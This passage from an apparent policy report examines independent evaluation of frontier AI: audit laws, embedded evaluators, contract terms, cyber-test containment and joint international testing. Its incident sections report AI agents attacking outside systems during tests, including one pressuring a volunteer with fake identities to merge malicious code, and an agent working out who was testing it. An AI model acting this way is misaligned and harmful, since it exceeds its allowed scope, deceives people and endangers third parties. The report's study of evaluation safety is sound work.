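| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Nothing for developers; the state may select up to five verifiers for a pilot | Not given in the summary |
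| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year by verifiers licensed mainly by CAISI | Not law |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Assessments of very large developers every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce | Not law |

Only Illinois so far requires developers to be audited, and the requirement does not take effect for more than a year. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must also publish summaries. The California laws regulate the evaluators, and SB 813 does not require developers to use designated verifiers.

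Illinois's duty is also narrow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the law as requiring a developer to retain a third party to audit "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include publishing a framework that describes how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, so an auditor might confirm that the company followed its framework without running a cyber test of its own. The law requires the auditor to be competent and financially independent, but the developer hires the auditor and so still has an incentive to choose a lenient one.

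In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which presumably helps it defend itself if sued. That should encourage companies to volunteer, but also to look for the easiest of the five verifiers. The state limits how easy any verifier can be by setting the risk standards itself.

The federal discussion draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Evaluators could then publish critical findings with less fear of being sued by developers, but careless evaluators would also be protected. The draft would also override some state AI laws, so developers can't yet be sure which audit rules will apply to them in 2028.

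Most other countries have less of an existing basis for independent evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on testing and found that 90 involved self-assessment, while 30 allowed for an independent third party. The independent checks mostly came from financial supervision and data protection. Dubai's financial centre, for example, built its certification scheme on its data protection commissioner's existing power to accredit certifiers. A government without an AI law may already have a similar power it can use.

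The EU requires developers that have signed its code of practice to use qualified, independent outside evaluators, but the meaning of "independent" is still under discussion. In June 2026 the AI Office asked experts for advice on that question, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with employee-like access inside a developer, so they can examine things that AISI can't learn by testing a model it is sent, such as whether the company's own monitoring works. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluators couldn't question the model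 involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon did the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to competitors. Possible precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from being embedded at two developers at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened in some of the talks.

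Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. New evaluators' first reports are the most likely to contain surprising findings.

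#### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, with Faculty leading the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for access or reporting. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, about two and a half times AISI's average budget. Not all of this money will pay for tests, but it could still make it harder for governments to hire specialists.

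More than 100 AI researchers published a letter the same day with three minimum conditions for evaluators:

- No frontier developer should own or govern them.
- They should have no other significant commercial business with the developers.
- They should take no payment that depends on their findings.

Accenture appears to meet the first condition but fail the second, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). The published details don't show whether it meets the third. Scale AI, the American institute's authorised evaluator, would have trouble meeting the first because Meta owns 49% of it.

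Anthropic pays Accenture directly but told AFP that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic will add other evaluators and that Accenture will work for other developers. A second evaluator could catch what Accenture misses, especially if it is METR, which was discussing a role that it would fund itself.

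#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher. In many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessment teams, and it selects which employees Apollo may interview. It can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine has a conflict of interest, since it disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI and the assessors published much of the information the article relies on.

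Apollo's publication terms are better than its access terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It has less freedom to publish what it learns in interviews. For example, if an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a month, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

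These terms also depend on employees being willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell Apollo. An embedded evaluator needs a way to receive information without revealing who provided it.

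*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to raise serious concerns with the company's board. It cites on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production as precedents. But American law gives inspectors in those industries a right of entry, whereas OpenAI invited its assessors and need not renew the invitation after four months.

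#### How the alternatives compare with a government contract

| Question | Government contract | Illinois audit | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Government | Developer, within legal limits | Developer |
| Who pays? | Government | Presumably the developer | Developer, or the evaluator from its own funds |
| Must the developer take part? | Not in the UK; the EU can compel access | Yes, from 2028 | No |
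| What does the evaluator see? | The model versions the developer supplies | Evidence of compliance; model access unclear | Internal systems, staff and documents, within agreed limits |
| Who controls publication? | Usually the government, where terms are public | Developer publishes a summary | They negotiate it |

A government contract gives the best protection against a developer that wants a friendly evaluator. Embedded evaluators learn the most about what happens inside a company, and only the Illinois law requires developers to take part. Governments could combine these approaches. A law could require large developers to admit an evaluator that the government selects, and a fund could recover the cost from those developers.

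### When the government is the one applying pressure

When a government pays for an evaluation, the evaluator is protected from pressure by the developer but still exposed to pressure from ministers, who may want investment from the developer or may have just praised a model that the evaluator finds dangerous.

Critics can point to AISI's change of remit. By its own account, the institute once listed societal impacts among its main testing priorities, including the manipulation of people's beliefs and whether AI advice is safe. When it was renamed in February 2025, its focus moved away from bias. A contractor that specialised in bias would suddenly have lost a likely customer, even though nobody had disputed the quality of its work.

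One reply is that elected ministers are entitled to decide what public money buys, and the government announced the change openly. Neither the renaming nor the choice to test cyber attacks before bias is evidence that AISI altered or buried a finding. The institute also did not abandon the wider subject, since six months later it signed a contract with Prolific that allowed for at least 20 studies of how AI affects people.

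These replies are a stronger defence against the charge of suppression than against the charge of steering. The public can see that the priorities changed, but not which tests AISI considered and dropped, or which finished reports stayed inside government. RAND Europe's contract gives officials the final decision on publication. In November 2026 the Prime Minister had AISI publish a letter about growing risks, so the government will sometimes release alarming advice. But the decision was his, and another prime minister could have kept the letter private.

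Private verifiers have this problem too, because a state that licenses them can change the standards or withdraw the licence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing them may need protection from political changes. A public institute could have a modest version of this protection if it published its testing priorities each year, with reasons for dropping any, and gave a parliamentary committee confidential access to unpublished reports. Contractors should also have more than one public client where possible, so that losing a minister's favour doesn't put them out of business.

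### Testing a contract clause by clause

A hypothetical £1 million contract requires a firm to build a cyber range, run an unreleased model on it and report within three months. The firm already sells ranges to two developers, including the one that made the model. Eight clauses in the draft contract affect the firm's independence.

1. *The government selects the model and the threat; the firm selects the methods.* This is a sensible division. The government should add that the report will list any test the firm recommended and officials refused, so that a narrow scope doesn't look like the firm's idea.

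2. *The government pays the last 25% when it is satisfied with the report.* The firm would have £250,000 riding on whether officials like its conclusions. The payment should depend on things the firm can deliver whatever the model does, such as a working solution to the range and complete logs.

3. *The firm will disclose any interest it considers material.* A firm with a conflict is the wrong judge of its importance. Officials should require the name of every developer that has paid it in the past two years, the share of its revenue from each, and any shares that project staff or their immediate families hold in the developer.

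4. *The firm may continue unrelated work for the developer.* The researchers' letter would rule this firm out if the work is significant, and a government with another capable bidder should choose the other one. If there is nobody else, the firm can build the range while the government's staff run the model and score the results. The firm should also agree not to sell the developer a similar range for a year.

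5. *Project staff may not join the developer for six months afterwards.* Six months is probably enough for people who saw only this test, but the contract has to say who pays them during that time. It should also keep recent employees of the developer off the project, which the draft forgets.

6. *The developer may withdraw the model at any time.* The developer isn't a party to this contract, so the government can't forbid it here and should deal with it in its own access agreement. What it can do here is pay the firm for the work already done and let it report that the evidence was insufficient. Otherwise a developer could avoid a bad result by ending the test early.

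7. *The firm will publish nothing without the consent of the government and the developer.* This gives two vetoes over the findings, and either party could use its veto without giving a reason. A better clause would allow both 30 days to identify trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. After that, the firm could publish its overall conclusion, an outline of its methods and a statement of whether the redactions matter. Someone whom neither party controls should settle disputes. If the firm finds an immediate danger, it should be able to tell a named authority outside the contracting department on the same day.

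8. *The government may end the contract on 14 days' notice without giving a reason.* Governments often want this right because priorities and budgets change, but an official could also use it on the day an unwelcome draft arrives. The government can keep it if the publication rights in clause 7 survive termination and cover the results the firm has already obtained.

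## Running dangerous tests safely with outside partners

To find out whether a model can attack a computer network, an evaluator has to let it try. If the test network is connected to the internet, the model may attack somebody who never agreed to take part. This happened several times in 2026, in tests run by a government institute, a developer and a private firm. Choosing an evaluator with no conflicts of interest doesn't prevent this, because it can still leave a connection open.

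AISI had already warned in 2025, in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, that more capable models are harder to test safely. That year it also released tools for running models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had worked out which organisation was testing it. In early July its engineers were using frontier models to look for faults in the platform's configuration, and later that month AISI had an incident of its own.

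### AISI's incident in July 2026

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block misuse). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
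|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

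In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

The internet connection was open by design, so no agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had judged the risk of an open connection acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. That can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the agents had everything they needed.

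The behaviour began on Saturday 25 July, but the alert came only on the following Tuesday morning, from general security monitoring rather than anything designed to watch the test. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour. Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly", but only the response after the alert was quick. AISI has not blamed weekend staffing, but an institute whose tests run for days needs someone on duty at weekends.

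### The tests involving Irregular

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a private firm that tests models for several developers. DSIT hired it under its former name in January 2024, and AISI published research with it earlier in 2026. In their statements, the companies do not connect the incidents below with Irregular's work for AISI.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, all involving Irregular. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had reached the internet from Irregular's test environment, or while interacting with it, and then entered the systems of three organisations. OpenAI and Meta disclosed their own cases within a week.

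| Developer | What happened | Who found it | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three incidents over six runs, involving three models | Anthropic, in a later review | Unauthorised access to three organisations' live systems |
| OpenAI | A model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target | Unclear; Irregular investigated | None found beyond the site's own data |
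| Meta | A model exploited a weakness in an outside company's service | Irregular, which told Meta | Still under investigation in August |

Google reportedly disclosed a similar case in September. Anyone citing it should check Google's own statement for Irregular's role.

Meta and Anthropic describe Irregular's responsibility differently. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and its testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and CyberScoop quotes it as saying that "many factors contributed". Irregular told the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according to Nairametrics' *Meta AI hacks another company during security test,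 deepens safety fears* (2026). If so, Meta has blamed Irregular for a fault that Anthropic regards as partly its own. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell whose job it was to check that the environment was sealed.

Irregular stresses that no model escaped a sandbox or did anything sophisticated. That makes the models look less alarming, but it reflects worse on the test environment, because a basic check for internet access should have found the problem. OpenAI reported that Irregular paused the evaluations, added safeguards and notified the affected outsiders. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the firm's measures and promises a white paper on running such tests securely.

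A critic quoted by The Record objected that Irregular's post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and offered no criteria for outsiders to verify them. The firm also said there were "no active issues today" while its audit was still under way. That statement is consistent with an unfinished audit if the firm had fixed every problem it knew about, but a client should wait for the audit before relying on it.

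Irregular was not responsible for every incident that summer. ComplexDiscovery points out that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test environment. In another case, involving a Kimi model, the firm Frontier Security was running AISI's benchmark software. A government that adopts AISI's free software therefore still has to secure the network it runs on.

### What AISI changed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) promised to make three changes before restarting the cyber tests it had paused. On 1 October it reported that it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency.

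The first was tighter control of internet access. AISI already used detailed network controls in every evaluation except the July test. Staff now have to justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default on AISI's cyber ranges. But a real attacker can look things up and download tools, so a model that can't may appear weaker than it is. Evaluators can recover some of the realism by putting approved copies of common tools inside the range.

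AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had called for this in August, when he warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough" (NCSC). Evaluators should count stopped runs separately, because if the grader records them as failures, a model stopped for attacking an outsider will look less capable than it is.

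Finally, AISI redesigned its tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. It limits in advance how far such behaviour could spread, and checks that the task can be solved within the rules. The working solution that DSIT required from SpecterOps can therefore also help prevent impossible tasks, which may have pushed some agents out of bounds.

AISI called these changes a first phase and resumed "most" of its evaluations, which implies that some were still on hold. In August it had also promised to audit past tests for similar behaviour and was discussing an independent review with METR. A government planning to rely on AISI's methods should ask which tests remain paused, what the audit found and whether METR has finished its review.

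The controls will have to keep getting stricter. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI ran that test entirely in simulation, so it could study the behaviour without putting anyone outside at risk.

### Whether outsourcing makes tests more dangerous

Anthropic's and AISI's figures can't show which arrangement is safer, although the raw numbers seem to favour contractors. Anthropic found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12. But Anthropic's total covers many kinds of cyber test, most of which presumably gave the model little reason or opportunity to attack anyone outside. AISI's covers one hard challenge with open internet access. Anthropic also counted only successful intrusions, whereas AISI counted attempts.

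AISI and OpenAI both had serious incidents in environments they ran themselves, so keeping tests in-house doesn't remove the danger. But outsourcing adds a handover, where each side may assume the other has checked the connection. According to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, neither Anthropic nor the organisations its models entered noticed the intrusions at the time. AISI took three days to notice its incident, but it was at least monitoring its own systems.

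A contractor's mistakes can also affect every developer that uses it. Problems in Irregular's test environment affected at least three developers within a few months. Irregular did alert Meta, and sharing a contractor could make repairs easier, because a firm that finds a fault while working for one client can fix it for all of them.

Giving outside evaluators access to models also creates more ordinary security risks. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, found that some of the largest were stolen or mishandled passwords, access that nobody revoked, and users with more privileges than they needed, according to Bug's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*.

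On this evidence, hiring a contractor to build a test adds little risk, but hiring one to run live attacks probably adds some, mainly because it becomes less clear who is monitoring them. Most institutes would be safer having the contractor build the range and their own staff run it.

A very small institute may be an exception. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, nearly all the working time of the five-person core team costed earlier. Such a team should use only sealed ranges that it can switch off overnight, or pay a specialist to monitor longer runs.

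### What UK notices reveal about security terms

DSIT's notices cover the protection of information better than the control of agents. The table draws on the notices for AISI's planned framework, its security testing by Arcanum and its security support from Avella.

| Term | What the notices state | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Security certification | Bidders for the framework would need Cyber Essentials | Whether firms that run agents need anything stronger |
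| OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material | Suppliers would hold it and follow a "Security Requirement and Plan" | The plan, which DSIT would release only with the tender |
| Penetration testing | Up to 20 applications a year, to the CHECK standard | The findings, and whether suppliers' own systems get the same tests |
| Authority to stop a run | Nothing | Who has it, and whether the supplier still gets paid |
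| Incident reporting | Nothing | Deadlines, and who tells the victims |
| Liability | Nothing | Any cap, and who pays for harm to outsiders |

The standard terms for the government's supplier lists may fill some of these gaps. But officials wrote those terms for ordinary services, so they may not cover an attack by a model on a third party.

According to DSIT's framework notice, the government's Cyber Essentials scheme gives "basic protection from the most prevalent forms of threat coming from the internet". It is a sensible minimum for any supplier, but it is designed to keep attackers out, and in the 2026 incidents the problem started inside the test and spread outwards. A contract for live testing should therefore also require the supplier to prove that an agent can't reach anything that isn't on an approved list, and to prove it again whenever the network changes.

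Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission, has the same limitation unless the buyer widens the test's scope. DSIT chose Arcanum on price alone to run tests to the CHECK standard, which the NCSC sets for firms that test government systems. If the £150,000 paid for tests of 20 applications in one year, each test cost £7,500. For a similar sum, a buyer could probably have an independent tester look for ways out of a contractor's range before the first run.

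OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking for the more sensitive information within OFFICIAL, the lowest of the UK's three classification levels. Test questions and records of what a model did could qualify. The contract should name the people who may see this material and the systems that may store it, and require access to expire automatically when the work ends.

### Stopping a test, reporting an incident and paying for harm

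The person watching a run, the contractor's security lead and the institute's security lead should each be able to stop it without asking permission. If another firm supplies security staff, as Avella has for AISI, the contract should specify whether they have this authority too. DSIT's summary of the Avella contract does not mention it. The developer can usually cut off a closed model as well, because it runs on the developer's servers, so the institute needs an emergency contact at the developer.

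A false alarm does far less harm than an attack on a real company. Stopping ten runs on the range "The Last Ones" would waste at most about $850 in model costs, at the price AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On Zero Energy it could also waste two days. The contract should guarantee that the supplier is paid for runs stopped in good faith, or its staff will hesitate to stop them. Governments may eventually get stronger powers. Nairametrics reports that American lawmakers introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down rogue models.

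A contractor should telephone the institute within an hour of suspecting that an agent has reached an outsider, and should keep every log. The contract must also specify who will warn the victim. AISI notified GitHub, the software-hosting platform its agents had used, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and alert the users they had contacted. Eastern Eye reports that AISI also informed the NCSC and the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, but the article wrongly describes the 122 runs as 122 AI systems, so AISI would need to confirm that it made these reports. UK law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a serious breach of personal data, and a slow contractor could use up most of that time.

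The final incident report should give a date and a named owner for each fix, and a test that someone else can repeat. Critics found these missing from Irregular's post. The contractor also needs permission to warn its other clients, because a strict confidentiality clause could otherwise leave a second developer using the same faulty environment for weeks.

The party that controls a risk should be liable for it. If the institute orders a test with the internet open, as AISI did in July, it should bear the cost of any foreseeable harm. If it orders a sealed test and the contractor leaves a connection open, the contractor should bear that cost. The government's access agreement should also require developers to disclose any known tendency of a model to attack outsiders before they hand it over.

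These terms divide the cost between the parties and do not limit what a victim can claim. Suppose a £500,000 contract caps the contractor's liability at the contract price, and an agent does £3 million of damage to a company outside the test. If the company recovers the full amount from the government, the government can recover only £500,000 from the contractor. Removing the cap would stop specialists from bidding, because a firm of 15 people could not pay £3 million and might not find an insurer willing to cover it. The work would then go to large consultancies that can carry the risk but may know less about containing an agent. It would be better to set the cap at an amount the firm can insure, and to remove it if the firm ignores an order to stop or hides an incident.

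## Sharing evaluation work between countries

Testing frontier models takes money, scarce specialists and someone on duty whenever an agent is running, so a small country may prefer to rely on tests that other governments have already run. This works for some questions. If AISI finds that a model can complete an attack on a simulated network, the model has that ability in Nairobi or Canberra too, and repeating the test there would add little. But a test in English is much weaker evidence of whether the model would help with fraud in Swahili. Foreign institutes also choose tests that matter to their own ministers, and they may not share everything they find.

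Developers also have a reason to want governments to share evaluation work. CEPA, an American think tank, warns that if every government develops its own standards, companies could face a confusing set of overlapping tests.

### The international network

The main forum for sharing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

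The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also set up institutes, but none of them is a member in its own right.

The network mostly works on methods. Its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), came out around the time of a July meeting in Seoul and covers automated tests, in which software rather than a person scores each answer. The guidance explains how to choose tests, keep settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's abilities and keep useful logs. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the intended readers as third-party evaluators and organisations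 that assess models for governments and businesses. With common methods, a country that relies on others' results can check how an institute got a score before using it. The network plans further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

Some members have also published their own advice. The French institute recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with light tests. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold dangerous datasets and techniques for getting round safeguards. A country without its own tests for biological or cyber risks therefore can't expect to find the best ones online.

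Members also bring national interests to the network. In February 2026 NIST announced that CAISI would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. That September Burnham called for a "single set of global principles and standards", while Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. Members can probably still agree on methods despite such a dispute, but that agreement does not give any of them the right to test the next model.

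### Three joint testing exercises

A joint testing exercise is an evaluation that several national institutes design or run together. The network had published three by October 2026. The table summarises them using records from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a November 2026 study by researchers at Oxford, the Centre for AI Security and Access, and the University of the Witwatersrand.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Models | Leads | Lesson about method |
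|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Three sets of questions, one of them in 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK and Singapore | English scores were far higher than Yoruba and Swahili scores, so they can't stand in for them |
| Second, February 2025 | Harmful requests in ten languages; cyber tasks | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B for the language tests | Singapore and Japan for languages; UK for cyber | The automated grader disagreed with people more than 5% of the time in six languages |
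| Third, July 2025 | Agents' handling of sensitive information and fraud; cyber tasks | Named in the exercise's own report | Singapore for information and fraud; UK for cyber | Graders disagreed with people 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the grading model |

In the second exercise, the institutes used more than 6,000 translated prompts, and people checked the automated grader's marks. Disagreement between the people and the grader was largest for Japanese, at 18.9%, and Telugu, at 15.0%. In the third exercise, disagreement was usually largest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

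Errors this large can hide real differences between models. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at a true rate *p*, and the grader gets a share *e* of answers wrong, equally often in each direction. The grader will then report a rate of:

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

Suppose one model gives harmful responses 10% of the time and another 30%. If an automated grader mislabels 15% of harmful and harmless responses alike, the measured rates are 22% and 36%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. With a 41% error rate, the measured rates are about 43% and 46%, and the two models look almost equally harmful. Real graders may make one kind of error more often than the other, which would distort the figures differently. A government should ask for human checks in its own language before it relies on an automated score from abroad.

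People who speak the language can also notice behaviour that a score leaves out. In Kiswahili, for example, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. Results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points.

The models in the first two exercises had open weights, so the institutes could work on them without a developer's permission. These exercises therefore don't show whether ten governments could share an unreleased closed model.

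### Who designs the tests and who runs them

The researchers distinguish between two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. It includes setting the overall rules, such as what counts as harm, and contributing tasks or translations under rules that someone else has set. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. An institute can have one without the other, which gives four configurations:

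| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls at least part of the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Others set the design** | Extractive collaboration: the evaluator supplies data, labour or some tasks. Example: Kenya's institute | Execution without design: the evaluator runs other people's tests. Example: the EU AI Office |
| **The evaluator leads the design** | Dependent innovation: the evaluator can't run or repeat its tests without outside help. Example: AfroBench, a benchmark for 64 African languages | Constrained independence: the evaluator designs and runs its tests, but has limited resources. Example: the South African company Lelapa AI |

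The researchers first applied this framework to 12 African evaluation projects. They then coded the roles of all ten network members in the joint exercises:

| Institute | Pilot | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| UK | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Advised on the cyber results | Did not take part |
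| Japan | Not named | Led and ran models | Language work only |
| Australia | Not named | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran cyber tests and added measures |
| France | Not named | Supplied a cyber test; no recorded runs | Wrote new tasks and ran its own tests |
| South Korea | Not named | Language work only | Ran its own variations of the tests |
| EU AI Office | Not named | Advised on the cyber results | Ran cyber tests |
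| Canada | Not named | Language work only | Language work and cyber analysis; no recorded runs |
| Kenya | Not named | Language work only | Wrote new tasks; no recorded runs |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran models, since the organiser of a test usually needs to run it to keep the settings consistent. Among the other members, Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each did so in the third. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs. Since Canada is a rich country, national income can't fully explain which members ran tests.

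Kenya's role in the design grew. In the second exercise, its staff annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the accompanying tools. Among members other than the leads, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Kenyan staff also helped analyse the cyber results and co-authored both papers.

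Kenyans wrote the tasks, but Singapore ran them on its own testing platform, Moonshot, and scored them with its own instruments. There is no record of Kenya running a model or having the right to repeat the tests. Kenyan officials who wanted to know whether a new model was better at phishing might have to ask Singapore to run the tasks again.

The researchers recommend that each participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise, and keep the right to reuse the data and tools it helped build. But if ten institutes all run tests differently, they might produce results that can't be compared. Australia's role suggests a compromise in which the lead runs the main tests and other members repeat the parts they care about most.

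Computing power may not be the main obstacle. In one of the 12 African projects, hospitals in five countries supplied ultrasound scans, while researchers in Barcelona did all the analysis on a single consumer graphics card. Tests of frontier agents need more computing power, but the example shows that cheap hardware doesn't guarantee local control.

#### What the records can't show

The study relies on published documents, which may describe the leads' work more fully than other members'. "None recorded" means that no report mentions a role, so Kenya may still have run models. The documents also don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and couldn't, or agreed to specialise in something else. The report on the pilot names only its three leads, so the roles of the other seven members are unknown.

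The sample is small and the latest exercise took place in July 2025, so the study is a poor guide to what each institute can do now. The researchers also acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The records still support the narrower conclusion that taking part in a joint exercise has not always given an institute a test it can run alone.

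Even AISI, the network's best-equipped member, depends on others for unreleased models. Under the same framework, an evaluator counts as having full control of its infrastructure only if a provider can't withdraw it. AISI had that control over open models, but developers can withdraw the closed ones, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two developers to do so.

### Agreements between two countries

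In April 2024 the UK and the US agreed to develop a shared approach to evaluations, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). They also agreed to share information subject to national laws and contracts, so a developer's contract with one country's institute could stop that institute from passing information to the other. AISI announced that the two institutes would also "share model access", but the government's summary of the agreement doesn't list this.

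Later that year the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December.

The cooperation continued after the American institute became CAISI, but the latest published example differs from earlier ones. In July 2026 the two institutes tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI (unrelated to Singapore's testing platform). CAISI (2026) published the results a week after the model's release and four days before its weights were due to become public.

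Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on AISI's range "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from 2% to 40%. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

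Other governments can use this kind of joint result with some confidence, because two institutes endorse it and anyone can repeat the ExploitBench part. But CAISI credits the work to both institutes jointly, so readers can't tell which one ran the models. The Kimi test also doesn't show whether the institutes still test unreleased American models together. They may do so without publishing the results.

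The UK signed a similar agreement with Australia on 25 May 2026. The two institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, work together on testing methods and carry out joint research. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement could also lead to staff exchanges. Neither that announcement nor the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) mentions access to unreleased models.

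Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed, so at first most of the knowledge will probably pass from the UK to Australia. But Australians had already run models in two joint exercises, so they had some experience to build on. Australia also has an agreement with Canada to exchange information on tools and evaluations and do joint research, so countries can work together without going through the UK. In June 2026, the UK issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany, which shows that two-country agreements can include governments outside the network.

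### What transfers easily and what doesn't

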